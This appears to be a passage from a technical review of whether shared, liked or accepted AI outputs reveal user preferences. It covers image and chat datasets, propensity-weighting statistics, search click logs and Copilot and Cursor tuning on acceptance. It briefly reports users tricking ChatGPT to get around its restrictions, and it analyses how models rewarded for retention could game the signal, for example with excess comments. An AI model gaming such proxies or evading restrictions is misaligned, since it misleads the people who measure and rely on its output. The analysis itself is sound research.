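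Much of what distinguishes one generated image from another comes from the prompt, before the user has any outputs to choose from. Chen and Zou checked this in DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion images from Discord. By an automatic measure of similarity, two images made from the same prompt were on average about half as far apart as two images from different prompts. For images shared on Twitter, the tweets often don't describe the image, let alone give the prompt, so the researchers used another program to write captions. They found that intricate portraits became more common over the period, while natural scenes and animals became less common. People may have come to like portraits more, asked for more of them, or found that newer models could now draw faces.

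TWIGMA also contained a group of images, often sexual and in styles such as anime, that was missing from DiffusionDB. People may be especially likely to post such images, or they may have generated more of them with the models and in the period that TWIGMA covers. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because DiffusionDB covers one month and one model, whereas TWIGMA covers many models over more than two years.

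### What a like measures

Likes come from people who saw the picture, but they also depend partly on who posted it. Chen and Zou compared each image with its five closest matches in ArtBench, a collection of 60,000 human artworks. The least similar fifth of images averaged 31.9 likes, 32% more than the 24.1 averaged by the most similar fifth. Among accounts in the same follower band (under 500, 500 to 5,000, or over 5,000), the difference shrank to 19%. The next least similar fifth drew 12% more likes than the most similar fifth, and the two after that were within 2% of it. When the researchers compared the images with ordinary web images instead of art, the 19% difference fell to 10%.

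The 95% interval for the 19% figure runs from 18% to 19%, which is implausibly narrow. It comes from a Poisson regression, which assumes that likes vary about as much as independent random events would. Real likes vary far more because a few posts go viral. The two raw averages alone had margins of error of about 7% and 11%.

It's also unclear what people are rewarding with the extra likes. Chen and Zou found that many of the popular images that differed most from human pictures were sexual anime images. They warn against treating likes as a measure of aesthetic or creative value. Some people evidently like these images, but a developer would learn little from them about what makes a good landscape.

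The number of likes also depends on how many people saw the picture. Follower bands correct for this only roughly, since the top band includes both an account with 6,000 followers and one with 6 million. The platform's ranking also affects how many people see a picture. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) cites research in which social media algorithms amplified AI posts and created cycles of engagement around viral ones.

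Sorting posts by reactions can also change what a researcher thinks people post about. For *Interrogating AI*, Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2024) studied posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. They began with the 200 most-commented posts, expecting these to show popular uses. Those posts were mostly alike and skewed towards controversy, so the researchers switched to a random sample.

### A few people post most of the images

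In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied about 2.5 million images from posts about the US presidential election between July and September 2024. They classified the images using GPT-4o, which labeled 12.3% of those it could process as AI-generated. About 10% of the people who shared images posted 80% of the AI-generated ones.

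That concentration is less extreme than it sounds, because only 23% of image sharers posted any AI images. The 10% are about four in ten of those who did. But if a developer gives every post equal weight, the tastes of these prolific posters still largely determine the result. Giving every person equal weight would reduce the problem, but it would still leave out people who never post.

It's also doubtful that prolific posters choose images because they like them. Chen and colleagues examined 128 "superspreaders", the top 1% of regular AI-image sharers ranked by how many widely reposted AI images they had. Of these, 88 had a clear political affiliation, and 64 of those leaned right. Their scores on a test for automated accounts clustered around 0.2 and 0.6, and a score above 0.5 suggests a bot. A campaigner may post a picture of an opponent because it is ugly, and a bot's posts don't reflect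 personal taste.

About 83% of superspreaders also had an advantage in exposure because they subscribed to X Premium, which gives their posts priority in replies and searches. A developer who took reposts as evidence of quality would partly be measuring who had paid for a subscription.

In the study, GPT-4o did well on a test set in which half the images were AI-generated, but AI images were much rarer in the election data. If it wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary images as AI-generated, those mistakes would make up more than a quarter of everything it flagged. Political posts during an election are also an unusual sample, and people who post fantasy art may behave differently.

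### Shared and logged conversations

Researchers can compare the conversations people shared with those of other people who had agreed to be recorded. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) set up a public website where anyone who consented to the collection of their chats could use ChatGPT models for free, without an account. The first release has about a million conversations, and a later one has 3.2 million.

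Yan and colleagues compared these logs with ShareChat, their collection of publicly shared conversations. Conversations in ShareChat averaged 4.62 turns (a user's message and the reply), compared with 1.61 in WildChat. An automatic filter flagged 2.9% of user turns in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Yan and colleagues suggest that people share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. That sounds plausible, but the pattern is less clear when other collections are included. ShareGPT is an older set of conversations that users chose to share, and LMSYS-Chat-1M consists of logs from a website for trying out chatbots.

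| Collection | Source | Turns per conversation | Toxic user turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Shared by users | 3.51 | 0.16% |
| ShareChat | Shared by users | 4.62 | 2.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Logs | 2.02 | 3.08% |
| WildChat, first release | Logs | 2.54 | 6.05% |
| WildChat, later release | Logs | 1.61 | – |

Shared conversations are longer in every comparison here, but the size of the gap depends on which release of WildChat is used. Yan and colleagues took their length and toxicity figures from different releases. The gap also depends on the product. Shared ChatGPT conversations averaged 5.28 turns, while those from Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, averaged only 1.41, which is below the WildChat average.

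The toxicity figures give much weaker evidence of an effect of sharing. ShareChat's rate is 18 times that of ShareGPT, the other shared collection, but nearly the same as that of the LMSYS logs. WildChat may also be unusually toxic. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust No Bot* that its users may have had an incentive to bring it sensitive or disallowed requests, and most of the toxic user turns were sexual.

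Story writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but not in a sample with one conversation per IP address, so a few heavy users accounted for much of it. ShareGPT had much higher rates of explanation, information retrieval and code generation than WildChat, which the researchers think is probably because users chose what to share. If so, a developer who trained on shared conversations would see relatively few stories, even from people who enjoy having a chatbot write them.

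Other differences make the comparison harder still. About three-quarters of the conversations in WildChat's first release used GPT-3.5, and nearly half came from the United States, Russia and China. ShareChat covers five products and runs up to October 2025, and 18% of it is in Japanese. Its links came from the Internet Archive, so ShareChat would usually miss a link sent privately to a colleague but might include one from a popular Reddit thread.

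One comparison gives no sign that shared conversations are better training data than logs. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model, on WildChat logs. They used the same settings as for Vicuna, a chatbot trained on conversations shared through ShareGPT. On a test where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the model trained on logs scored 6.35 and Vicuna scored 6.13. The difference is small, and it may be due to better answers or a wider range of requests in the logs.

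### Sharing an answer and being satisfied with it

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* found that users checked or challenged a chatbot's answer in 30.3% of 250,523 exchanges in ShareChat, against 25.2% of 118,121 in WildChat. In each exchange, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. A language model classified the replies as accepting, checking (such as asking for a source) or challenging (disputing or correcting the answer). If people shared conversations because they were satisfied, the rate should be lower in ShareChat than in WildChat.

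With so many exchanges, the five-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the confounds are serious. The study used only English conversations, and for WildChat only those from the United States. Users who opened with a technical problem questioned answers more persistently than those who wanted help with writing, so a different mix of tasks could produce a gap. The shared conversations were also about twice as long. One person reviewed a sample of the replies that the model had labeled as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

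A user who challenges an answer may still end up satisfied. Someone may point out a bug, get a working fix and share the conversation because of the fix. The study can't show this because it counted only answers that got a reply, which excludes the final answer, and that may be the one the user wanted to share. The 30.3% therefore doesn't show that people share bad conversations, but it does make it hard to assume that the user liked every answer in a shared conversation.

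Yan and colleagues had a language model list what each user wanted in publicly shared conversations and judge whether the chatbot had delivered it. It judged that Claude fully met 88% of requests, ChatGPT 83%, Gemini 77% and Perplexity 67%. So even in conversations that people made public, 12% to 33% of requests were not fully met, depending on the product. Some of these failures may be mistakes by the judge, which agreed with human reviewers about 87% of the time. We also can't tell whether people are more likely to share successful conversations without the same measurement on unshared ones.

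### Mockery, warnings and showing off

People share outputs for many reasons besides wanting more like them. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng took a random sample of 372 posts made on the ChatGPT forum before 10 January 2023 and classified 201 (54%) as playful and only 47 as practical. The rest discussed the product without showing it in use. In 37 of the playful posts, users challenged ChatGPT to find its limits or expose mistakes. One user got it to insist that 27 is a prime number. In another 27 playful posts, users tried to trick it, mostly to get around its restrictions. A user who posts a wrong answer about prime numbers probably enjoyed it, but would not want the next model to give more wrong answers.

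Sharing an answer to make fun of it breaks the equation behind most of the correction methods, which holds only if people never keep what they dislike. Suppose people like 80% of a chatbot's answers. They post one in 1,000 of the answers they like and one in 100 of the answers they dislike. Out of 100,000 answers, they would post 80 that they liked and 200 that they disliked. PU learning and inverse weighting would count all 280 as liked, although people disliked 71% of them.

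The reasons for posting also change over time. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from the same forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. They argue that posts reflect what users consider worth posting about, and cite earlier research linking that judgement to novelty and strong emotion. Posts about uses such as programming became less common over the three years. These uses may have become routine, though some users may have moved to specialised forums. If people posted less about programming because ChatGPT had become good at it, a developer who relied on posts would wrongly conclude that they had lost interest.

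Strong emotion makes people post more. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum had about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. More than a quarter of that week's posts complained about the new model, the removal of its predecessor or lost conversations, and at least 30.5% of these complaints involved emotional support or attachment. Dai and colleagues cite OpenAI's count that companionship and social-emotional issues made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. The two percentages measure different things, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people are far more likely to post about some uses than others.

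Some posts are warnings. Among posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share that discussed chatbots' psychological effects on people rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025. Such a post may well quote a conversation that alarmed the person posting it.

The evidence on images is thinner and mostly about photos or small communities. *AuraMask* (2026), a paper on image filters, cites a study by Oeldorf-Hirsch and Sundar that identified four motives for sharing photos online, none of them picture quality: seeking and showcasing experiences, the technology's features, social connection and reaching out. A participant in *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025) valued AI images for Instagram because they could attract attention and hint at the participant's feelings without revealing too much. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that members of a Reddit community for people with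 AI partners shared flawed couple pictures with humour and affection, treating the glitches as part of the charm.

Programmers share conversations for more practical reasons. According to *What Developers Ask to ChatGPT in GitHub Pull Requests?* (2025), they typically use ChatGPT's technical explanations to argue a point when discussing proposed changes, or to justify a change. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2025) found that developers had added a description to 99% of the links to ChatGPT conversations in commits and 90% of those in pull requests. An analyst could use these descriptions to separate answers that people relied on from those they shared for other reasons. None of the studies above asked a representative sample of people whether they liked the output they had shared, so the frequency of each motive is still unknown.

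### Sharing by accident

ChatGPT's sharing menu used to include a checkbox that made a conversation discoverable by search engines. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* cites a report that almost 4,500 conversations had appeared in Google results, some of them about mental health or relationships. Many users had apparently misunderstood the checkbox or ticked it by accident. OpenAI removed the option in the summer of 2025. Willison's blog quotes a company statement that the option had created too many opportunities for people to share things accidentally.

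Accidents like these complicate the positivity assumption. A public collection can include conversations about illness or loneliness that their owners would never have published on purpose, so the propensity for such topics may be low but not zero. However, when a collection has only a handful of conversations on a topic, each would need a very large weight, and nobody knows how large. Using these conversations also raises a privacy problem.

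People can also delete an output after sharing it. *DevGPT* (2023), a collection of ChatGPT links from programmers' websites, found 2,708 links in code files, of which 2,540 still worked. A later search would probably find fewer working links. Some owners may have deleted a conversation out of embarrassment and others to tidy up, so a dead link is not reliable evidence of dislike.

### The five assumptions

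ShareChat includes public view counts for its 17,305 Perplexity conversations, so an analyst could compare how often people who saw a conversation shared it further. But views begin only after the owner has made a conversation public, so an analyst can't tell from the counts how many good conversations stayed private. The company that runs the chatbot could find out by surveying its users.

For outsiders, the assumptions hold up much worse than they do for choices from a grid:

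| Assumption | Verdict for public sharing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People like what they keep | Often false | Users post mistakes to expose them (Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng); some prolific image accounts behave like bots (Chen and colleagues); users question or dispute 30.3% of qualifying answers in shared conversations |
| The propensity is constant | False | About 10% of image sharers posted 80% of the AI images; posting depends on novelty and emotion (Dai and colleagues) |
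| The propensity depends only on recorded features | Very unlikely | Motives, intended audiences and private links are mostly missing from the data; descriptions of links on GitHub are a partial exception |
| Positivity | Doubtful, and impossible to check from shared outputs alone | Accidental sharing exposed some private topics; untagged images and links outside web archives had no chance of inclusion |
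| The analyst knows the choice set | False | Public posts omit the outputs people didn't share, and image posts often omit the prompt |

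## What happens when the assumed propensities are wrong

Anyone who corrects a public collection of images or conversations has to guess most of the propensities. Some of the guesses will be wrong, but the preference ranking stays the same if every guess is off by the same factor.

### How a wrong guess carries through

Let e(x) be the true propensity and ê(x) the one a developer assumes. If people keep only what they like, they keep a share e(x) P(y=1 | x) of the outputs with features x. The developer divides that share by ê(x), so with unlimited data the estimate settles at

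P(y=1 | x) × e(x)/ê(x).

If every ê is twice the true value, every estimate is half what it should be and the order stays the same. Uneven mistakes are worse. Suppose people prefer B to A. The estimates put A first when

[ê(B)/e(B)] / [ê(A)/e(A)] > P(y=1 | B) / P(y=1 | A),

that is, when the ratio of the errors exceeds the ratio of the preferences.

In the log of portraits and diagrams, people like 40% of portraits and 60% of diagrams, a ratio of 1.5. If the developer has the right propensity for portraits (0.5) but assumes 0.2 for diagrams instead of 0.1, the ratio of the errors is 2. The estimates are then 20%/0.5 = 40% for portraits and 6%/0.2 = 30% for diagrams, which is the wrong order. Any assumed value above 0.15 for diagrams would reverse the order. The developer could detect a guess as low as 0.05, because it would imply that people like 120% of diagrams, but a guess that is too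 high still produces a possible percentage.

The same ratio appears when a developer trains a classifier with the negative weights described earlier. A liked output is kept with probability e, so its average loss is

e × [(1/ê) L⁺ + (1 − 1/ê) L⁻] + (1 − e) L⁻ = (e/ê) L⁺ + (1 − e/ê) L⁻.

With ê = 0.2 for diagrams, each liked diagram counts as half liked and half disliked. With ê = 0.05, it counts as two liked diagrams and minus one disliked diagram. Bekker and colleagues, who derived this bias, note that the propensities need to be accurate only for liked outputs, because disliked ones always contribute L⁻. They expect underestimates to do more damage than overestimates. Halving a propensity raises the weight on "liked" from 1 to 2, while doubling it lowers the weight only to 0.5.

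A developer who knows the class prior can correct an error that multiplies every propensity by the same factor. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so any common factor cancels. If the developer halves both propensities in the example, the estimated number of liked images is 1,000, and scaling that back to the correct 500 restores the 40% and 60%. Scaling can't fix an error that differs between groups. If the developer assumes a propensity of 0.2 for diagrams, scaling gives 57% for portraits and 43% for diagrams.

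### A few items with huge weights

Correct propensities can also give inaccurate estimates if some are very small. Suppose the model also produced 200 comics, and people like half of them but save only one in 200 of those they like. In 61% of logs, nobody saves a comic, so the estimate is 0%. In 30%, somebody saves exactly one, which counts as 200 liked comics, so the estimate is 100%. In the other 9%, the estimate is at least 200%. The estimates average to the correct 50%, but no single log gives that figure.

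One saved comic would have as much weight as all 100 kept portraits together. Statisticians measure this kind of dominance with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an item's weight. It is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give an equally precise average. The effective sample size is 74 for the 130 kept portraits and diagrams, and adding the comic lowers it to 11.

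Clipping the propensities at 0.05 would bring the effective sample size back up to 71, but the estimate for comics would average 5% instead of 50%. Clipping deliberately overestimates small propensities, so it can reverse a ranking just as an accidental overestimate can. The table shows this for diagrams, whose true propensity is 0.1. The typical error is in percentage points and combines bias and chance.

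| Lowest propensity allowed | Average estimate | Typical error, 50 diagrams | 500 diagrams | 5,000 diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 60% | 34 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 40% | 30 | 21 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Clipping at 0.15 slightly reduces the error when there are 50 diagrams, but it also makes diagrams look no better than portraits. With 500 or more diagrams, clipping only makes the estimate worse. A threshold that works for a small log should therefore be lowered as the log grows.

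### Missing kinds, hidden causes and mistaken saves

Weighting can't correct for a propensity of zero, because those items never appear in the log. Suppose 100 of the 300 diagrams that people like contain private information, so nobody ever saves them, and people save 15% of the other 200. The log still contains 30 diagrams. Weighting each by 1/0.15 recovers only the 200, so people appear to like 40% of diagrams, the same as portraits. Weighting each by 10, the inverse of the average propensity, gives the right total of 300 but attributes them all to diagrams without private information, so a model that could recognise the private ones would wrongly learn that nobody likes them.

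Causes that the log doesn't record are harder to reason about. Suppose the diagrams come in equal numbers from users with many followers, who share 18% of the ones they like, and users with few, who share 2%. The average over users is 10%. If both groups like 60% of diagrams, dividing by 0.1 gives the right answer and the missing follower counts do no harm. But suppose the users with many followers like 30% and the others like 90%. The share kept is then

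(0.30 × 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.02) / 2 = 3.6%,

and the estimate is 36%, below the 40% for portraits.

The mistake here is averaging the propensity over users instead of over liked diagrams. Three-quarters of the liked diagrams belong to users with few followers, so the average propensity of a liked diagram is 6%, and 3.6%/0.06 gives the correct 60%. A developer could measure that 6% without recording follower counts, by asking a random sample of users which diagrams they liked and checking how many of those they shared. This average would go out of date if the mix of users changed.

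Weighting also magnifies kept items that people disliked. If people save a share q of what they dislike, the estimate for a kind of output that they like with probability p becomes

[e p + q(1 − p)] / ê.

Suppose q is 2% for both kinds of image, perhaps because people save some failures as a joke. This adds six portraits to the log, which count as 12 liked ones and raise the estimate from 40% to 42%. It adds only four diagrams, but those count as 40 liked ones and raise the estimate from 60% to 68%. The effect is worst for outputs that people rarely save even when they like them. If the assumed propensity is 2% and nobody likes the output, a 2% rate of joke saves raises the estimate from 0% to 100%.

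The mistaken clicks that were harmless in search became rarer further down the page, as did clicks on relevant results. But there is no reason to expect joke saves to become rarer where sincere saves do.

### SCAR methods when propensities vary

Experimenters can measure the damage by starting with fully labelled data and hiding labels unevenly. Bekker and Davis did this with newsgroup posts in 12 tasks, such as telling science posts from recreation posts. Three words determined each post's propensity, which was 0.73 if all three appeared and 0.125 if none did. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the 12 tasks. F1 has a maximum of 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the positives and raises fewer false alarms.

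| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All labels available | 0.74 |
| True propensities | 0.69 |
| Propensities estimated by EM | 0.69 |
| SCAR, with the true label frequency | 0.65 |
| SCAR, with an estimated label frequency | 0.60 |
| A separate SCAR model for each combination of the three words | 0.38 |

Assuming SCAR gave results about 0.09 worse than estimating the propensities, although knowing the true label frequency closed roughly half of that gap. The last row shows the opposite mistake. Its assumption is correct, since the propensity is constant for each combination of words, but splitting the data eight ways left too little in each group to learn from. Here too, the researchers specified for the EM method which features could affect the labelling.

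In the later tests by Bekker and colleagues, treating every unlabelled item as negative sometimes beat the SCAR methods. Their explanation is that a SCAR method is meant to label the right *number* of items positive. If it picks the wrong items, it produces false positives as well as missing true ones, whereas treating every unlabelled item as negative mostly just misses some true positives.

Wrongly assuming SCAR also distorts estimates of how many positives there are. In *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, Kumar and Lambert (2023) created data with five subtypes of positive item, which were equally common among labelled items but occurred in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16 among the unlabelled positives. Some SCAR estimators look for the largest multiple of the labelled distribution that fits under the unlabelled one, so the rarest subtype limits their estimate. If the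 subtypes were perfectly distinguishable and half the unlabelled items were positive, these estimators would put the share of positives at 8%. On six real datasets with similar imbalances, five SCAR estimators usually underestimated the share once its true value reached 15%.

Kumar and Lambert's remedy is to sort the labelled items into clusters, estimate a share for each cluster and add the shares. The total was close to the true share on all six datasets. The method requires every subtype to appear among the labelled items. The developer also has to know in advance that SCAR fails, because their way of choosing the number of clusters never returns just one.

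Methods that drop SCAR do not win every test by a wide margin. Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski (2026), in *PU classification under Non-SCAR*, compared several methods based on logistic regression on 13 real datasets and one artificial one. When propensities varied, a method designed for SCAR was stable but did not consistently beat methods that first cluster the unlabelled data. Treating unlabelled items as negative remained competitive on AUC, especially when most positives had labels. Adding synthetic positive examples raised the AUC of the basic clustering method by 7.7% under SCAR but only 2.1% when propensities varied, with 30% of positives labelled in both cases. Teisseyre and colleagues point out that methods that allow for a varying propensity lose efficiency when it is constant.

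Getting the shape of the propensity function slightly wrong seems to matter less. Rejchel and colleagues tested JERM, which assumes a logistic propensity, on labels generated with the tenth power of a logistic function, which is close to a sudden step. With 30% of positives labelled, JERM still beat their earlier TM method on 15 of 20 datasets and lost on none. But in these simulations the most likely positives were also the most likely to be labelled, so they don't include the kind of error that reverses portraits and diagrams.

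The experiments in *PUe* have a similar limitation. Its normalised weights raised the accuracy of the non-negative estimator from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits and from 82.5% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 69.2% to 69.4% on Alzheimer's data. The weights come from a network trained to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones. This network estimates P(s=1 | x), which equals the propensity only for items that are certain to be positive. Using it as the propensity is reasonable for digits, since an image of a 4 is always even. In the log of portraits and diagrams, the network would return 0.2 and 0.06, the shares people kept. Weighting by their inverses and scaling to the class prior would give 50% for both kinds, whatever people preferred.

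### Baidu's search logs

All of these experiments used artificial labelling. The largest test on real behaviour uses the Baidu dataset, which has over 1.2 billion search sessions. In the paper that released the dataset, four well-known corrections for position did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

The original experiments had problems, so Hager and colleagues repeated them. The original team had used position bias values built into a software package instead of measuring the bias on Baidu. Over a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as a box listing what other people had searched for. The clearest sign of trouble was that putting the rated documents in random order scored higher than any of the trained models. The random order scored about 6.7 on DCG@10, a measure that adds up the expert ratings of the first ten results, with less credit for those further down.

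Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated the position bias from documents that had appeared at several ranks, and clipped the propensities at 0.1. They then trained small rankers on three sets of features: one from the language model released with the data, one from a language model they had trained themselves, and one of traditional measures, such as how well a document's words match the search. The table covers the first two sets. Better results have a lower error in predicting clicks and a higher experts' score.

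| Training method | Click error, original features | Experts' score, original features | Click error, new features | Experts' score, new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 0.246 | 6.11 | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 0.230 | 5.92 | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Two-tower model | 0.228 | 6.11 | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.229 | 6.26 | 0.215 | 7.66 |

Every correction improved the prediction of clicks, but inverse weighting made the rankings worse by the experts' standard on both of these sets. It did more harm when the researchers used it to train whole language models, lowering the score from 7.25 to 6.30 with one loss function and from 8.48 to 7.45 with another. Other choices mattered more than the correction. On the new features, switching from a loss that treats each result separately to LambdaRank, a loss based on the order of results, raised the score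 from 7.55 to 8.23 without any correction for position.

The propensities may have been wrong. The methods for estimating them agreed with one another, but Hager and colleagues suspect that documents changed rank because of context the dataset doesn't record rather than by chance. If so, methods that rely on those changes could share the same error. The study of two-tower models found in simulations that a model too simple to describe its users' behavior can also confuse relevance with position.

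Wrong propensities can't be the whole explanation, though. BM25, a decades-old formula that matches the words of a query with those of a document, scored 9.54 without any tuning, well above every model trained on clicks. Rankers trained on clicks with the BM25 score as an input produced worse rankings than BM25 alone. Even a perfect correction for position would leave the mismatch described earlier between the experts' ratings and the click log, and only 13% of the rated searches occur in the part of the log used for training. The Baidu results are therefore weak evidence that correcting for position fails to recover what *users* prefer. They are still good evidence that predicting clicks better doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

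### One or two clicks, then stop

Later papers mostly blame the position-based model. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) argues that real clicks involve more complicated biases than position bias, and that position and relevance are hard to separate because a good search engine ranks relevant results higher. Islam and colleagues also make the second point in arguing for a control function instead of propensities.

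Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) report in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* that, of the Baidu sessions with any clicks, about two-thirds have one click, a third have two, and only 1.2% have more. Users evidently stop once they have what they need, so on a page full of good results, most get no click even if the user looked at them. The same must happen with image grids, where a user who likes all four pictures may enlarge only one.

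They therefore add a probability for the whole page:

P(click on d) = P(user looks at d) × P(d is relevant) × P(the search gets a click).

DualIPW divides the weight of each click by both the chance that a user looks at that rank and the chance that the page gets a click. The method assumes that the second chance is higher when the page has more relevant results. If half of users look at a rank, a click there counts 2.5 times on a page with an 80% chance of getting a click, and five times on a page with a 40% chance. Pages with many good but unclicked results then have less influence on training.

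The method estimates the page factor by comparing the rank of the click with the rank where a preliminary model tends to place the best result in sessions of that type. The idea came from a pilot study in which models trained on sessions with a single click at rank 1 or 4 did better than those trained on sessions with a single click at rank 2 or 3. Yu and colleagues suggest that a phone screen usually fits three results, so somebody who scrolls to the fourth has probably rejected the first three.

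The scores below are for nDCG@10 on the experts' ratings, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.477 |
| Inverse weights for position | 0.493 |
| Raw clicks | 0.495 |
| Dual learning for position | 0.495 |
| Page weights only | 0.499 |
| Best earlier method (IOBM, which also uses clicks on neighbouring results) | 0.500 |
| DualIPW | 0.502 |

DualIPW did better than raw clicks by a small but significant 0.007. Most of the gain came from the page weights, and it was clearest on rare searches. BM25 came last here, unlike in the tests by Hager and colleagues, probably because the rankers' inputs included a relevance score from a strong pretrained model.

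The method's results are better supported than its theory. Yu and colleagues prove that DualIPW is unbiased if the page factor is the true probability that a search gets a click. But they removed every session without a click before training, so that probability can't be estimated from their data. The model instead gives the ten possible positions of a single click values that add up to 1. These values are useful as relative weights, but they aren't probabilities that a search gets a click. By the e/ê formula, any variation in the ratio of the true probabilities to these values passes directly into the estimates.

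*RewardRank* (2025) learns from whether a user clicked anything on the page instead of correcting individual clicks. It scored 8.42 on DCG@10, while Hager and colleagues measured 8.23 for LambdaRank and 7.88 for the better version of inverse weighting. Its score is higher than those of the small rankers, but slightly below that of Hager and colleagues' best language model trained on raw clicks and far below their result for BM25.

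### Reporting a range

A developer who can't be sure of the propensities can still work out how wrong they would have to be to change a conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. The developer picks a factor G, assumes that each true propensity lies between ê/G and Gê, and reports every preference that remains possible. If people keep a share k of some kind of output, the share they like lies between

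k/(Gê) and Gk/ê,

with an upper limit of 100%. The table applies this to the log of portraits and diagrams, starting from the correct guesses of 0.5 and 0.1.

| Largest error in a propensity (G) | Portraits liked | Diagrams liked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 40% | 60% |
| 1.2 | 33–48% | 50–72% |
| 1.5 | 27–60% | 40–90% |
| 2 | 20–80% | 30–100% |

Diagrams stay ahead as long as neither propensity is off by more than a factor of 1.22, the square root of 1.5. Beyond that, the two could tie if one guess is too high and the other too low. An accurate survey showing that people like half of all images would raise the limit only to 1.25.

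The method is most useful when the starting guess is bad. A developer who assumes 0.2 for diagrams gets the order wrong, but with G = 2 the reported ranges are 20–80% for portraits and 15–60% for diagrams. Both contain the truth, and because they overlap, the developer knows not to trust the ranking. The ranges can also be too pessimistic, because they allow for one guess being too high while the other is too low. If the developer has reason to think both guesses are off by a similar factor, it makes more sense to limit the ratio of the errors, which has to reach 1.5 before the order can change.

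If people save by mistake a share q of the diagrams they dislike, then they like a share (k − q)/(e − q) of all diagrams. With k = 0.06 and e = 0.1, that is 56% when q is 1% and 50% when q is 2%. Diagrams lose their lead over portraits only if q exceeds 3.3%, assuming that nobody saves portraits by mistake.

None of these ranges account for random variation, which is considerable in a log of this size. Even if the propensities were exactly right, the 20-point lead for diagrams would have a standard error of about 11 points, because it is based on 30 kept diagrams.

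The developer can't determine from the log how large G should be, and needs another source of data. Suppose a survey finds 100 diagrams that users liked, ten of which they had saved. The 95% interval for the propensity is about 5.5% to 17%, so people could like anywhere from 34% to all of the diagrams. But to find 100 liked diagrams, the developer would have to ask about roughly 167, and could use those answers to estimate the share people like to within about seven points, without using propensities.

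## What deployed systems learned from rewarding kept outputs

Correcting for uneven propensities works only while the propensities stay as the developer measured them, and training can change them. A model trained on what people keep can get more of its outputs kept by producing things people like more, but also by producing things they are more inclined to save or things whose faults they don't notice.

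In the log of portraits and diagrams, people save 20% of portraits and 6% of diagrams. If the developer rewards the model for every saved picture and lets it choose what to draw, it will learn to draw only portraits. People will then save 20% of its pictures instead of 13%, but like only 40% of them instead of 50%.

Several companies have described what happened when they tuned products on signals such as whether users kept an output. These accounts all come from the companies themselves, which often report percentage changes without the underlying rates.

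### Accepted code and retained code

Copilot completes code as a programmer types. GitHub originally tuned it for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 40% of 30-character suggestions and 20% of 300-character suggestions. The short ones add an average of only 12 characters per suggestion, compared with 60 for the long ones. Even if programmers later delete half of the accepted long code and none of the short code, the long suggestions still add an average of 30 characters, compared with 12 for the short ones.

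The company therefore also began to optimise for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. A later model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. It also cut the delay before a suggestion by 35%. This may explain some of the gain, since a late suggestion can arrive after the programmer has typed something else.

An early version of that model wrote overly long completions with too many comments. GitHub had trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. To fix the problem, GitHub penalised unnecessary comments. The company says the reward covered quality, relevance and helpfulness, so this episode doesn't show what happens when a model is trained on retention itself. But rewarding retention would probably do little to prevent excess comments, because they don't break the program and many programmers won't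 bother to delete them.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor's completion model, Tab, learned from acceptances directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

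0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two changes gives 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. They had fewer bad suggestions to ignore, which is an improvement, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean they got more useful code.

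GitHub reports a similar pattern for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next change. Each row of the table compares a 2025 release with the version in use at the time. The last column combines the other two, on the assumption that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
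| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In a search log, which results people see depends on the page and on how far down they look. With code suggestions, what programmers see also depends on the model, so the acceptance rates of two releases are measured on different sets of suggestions. Occasionally showing suggestions that the model would have withheld would make the comparison fairer, but it would also make the tool somewhat worse for the programmers who see them.

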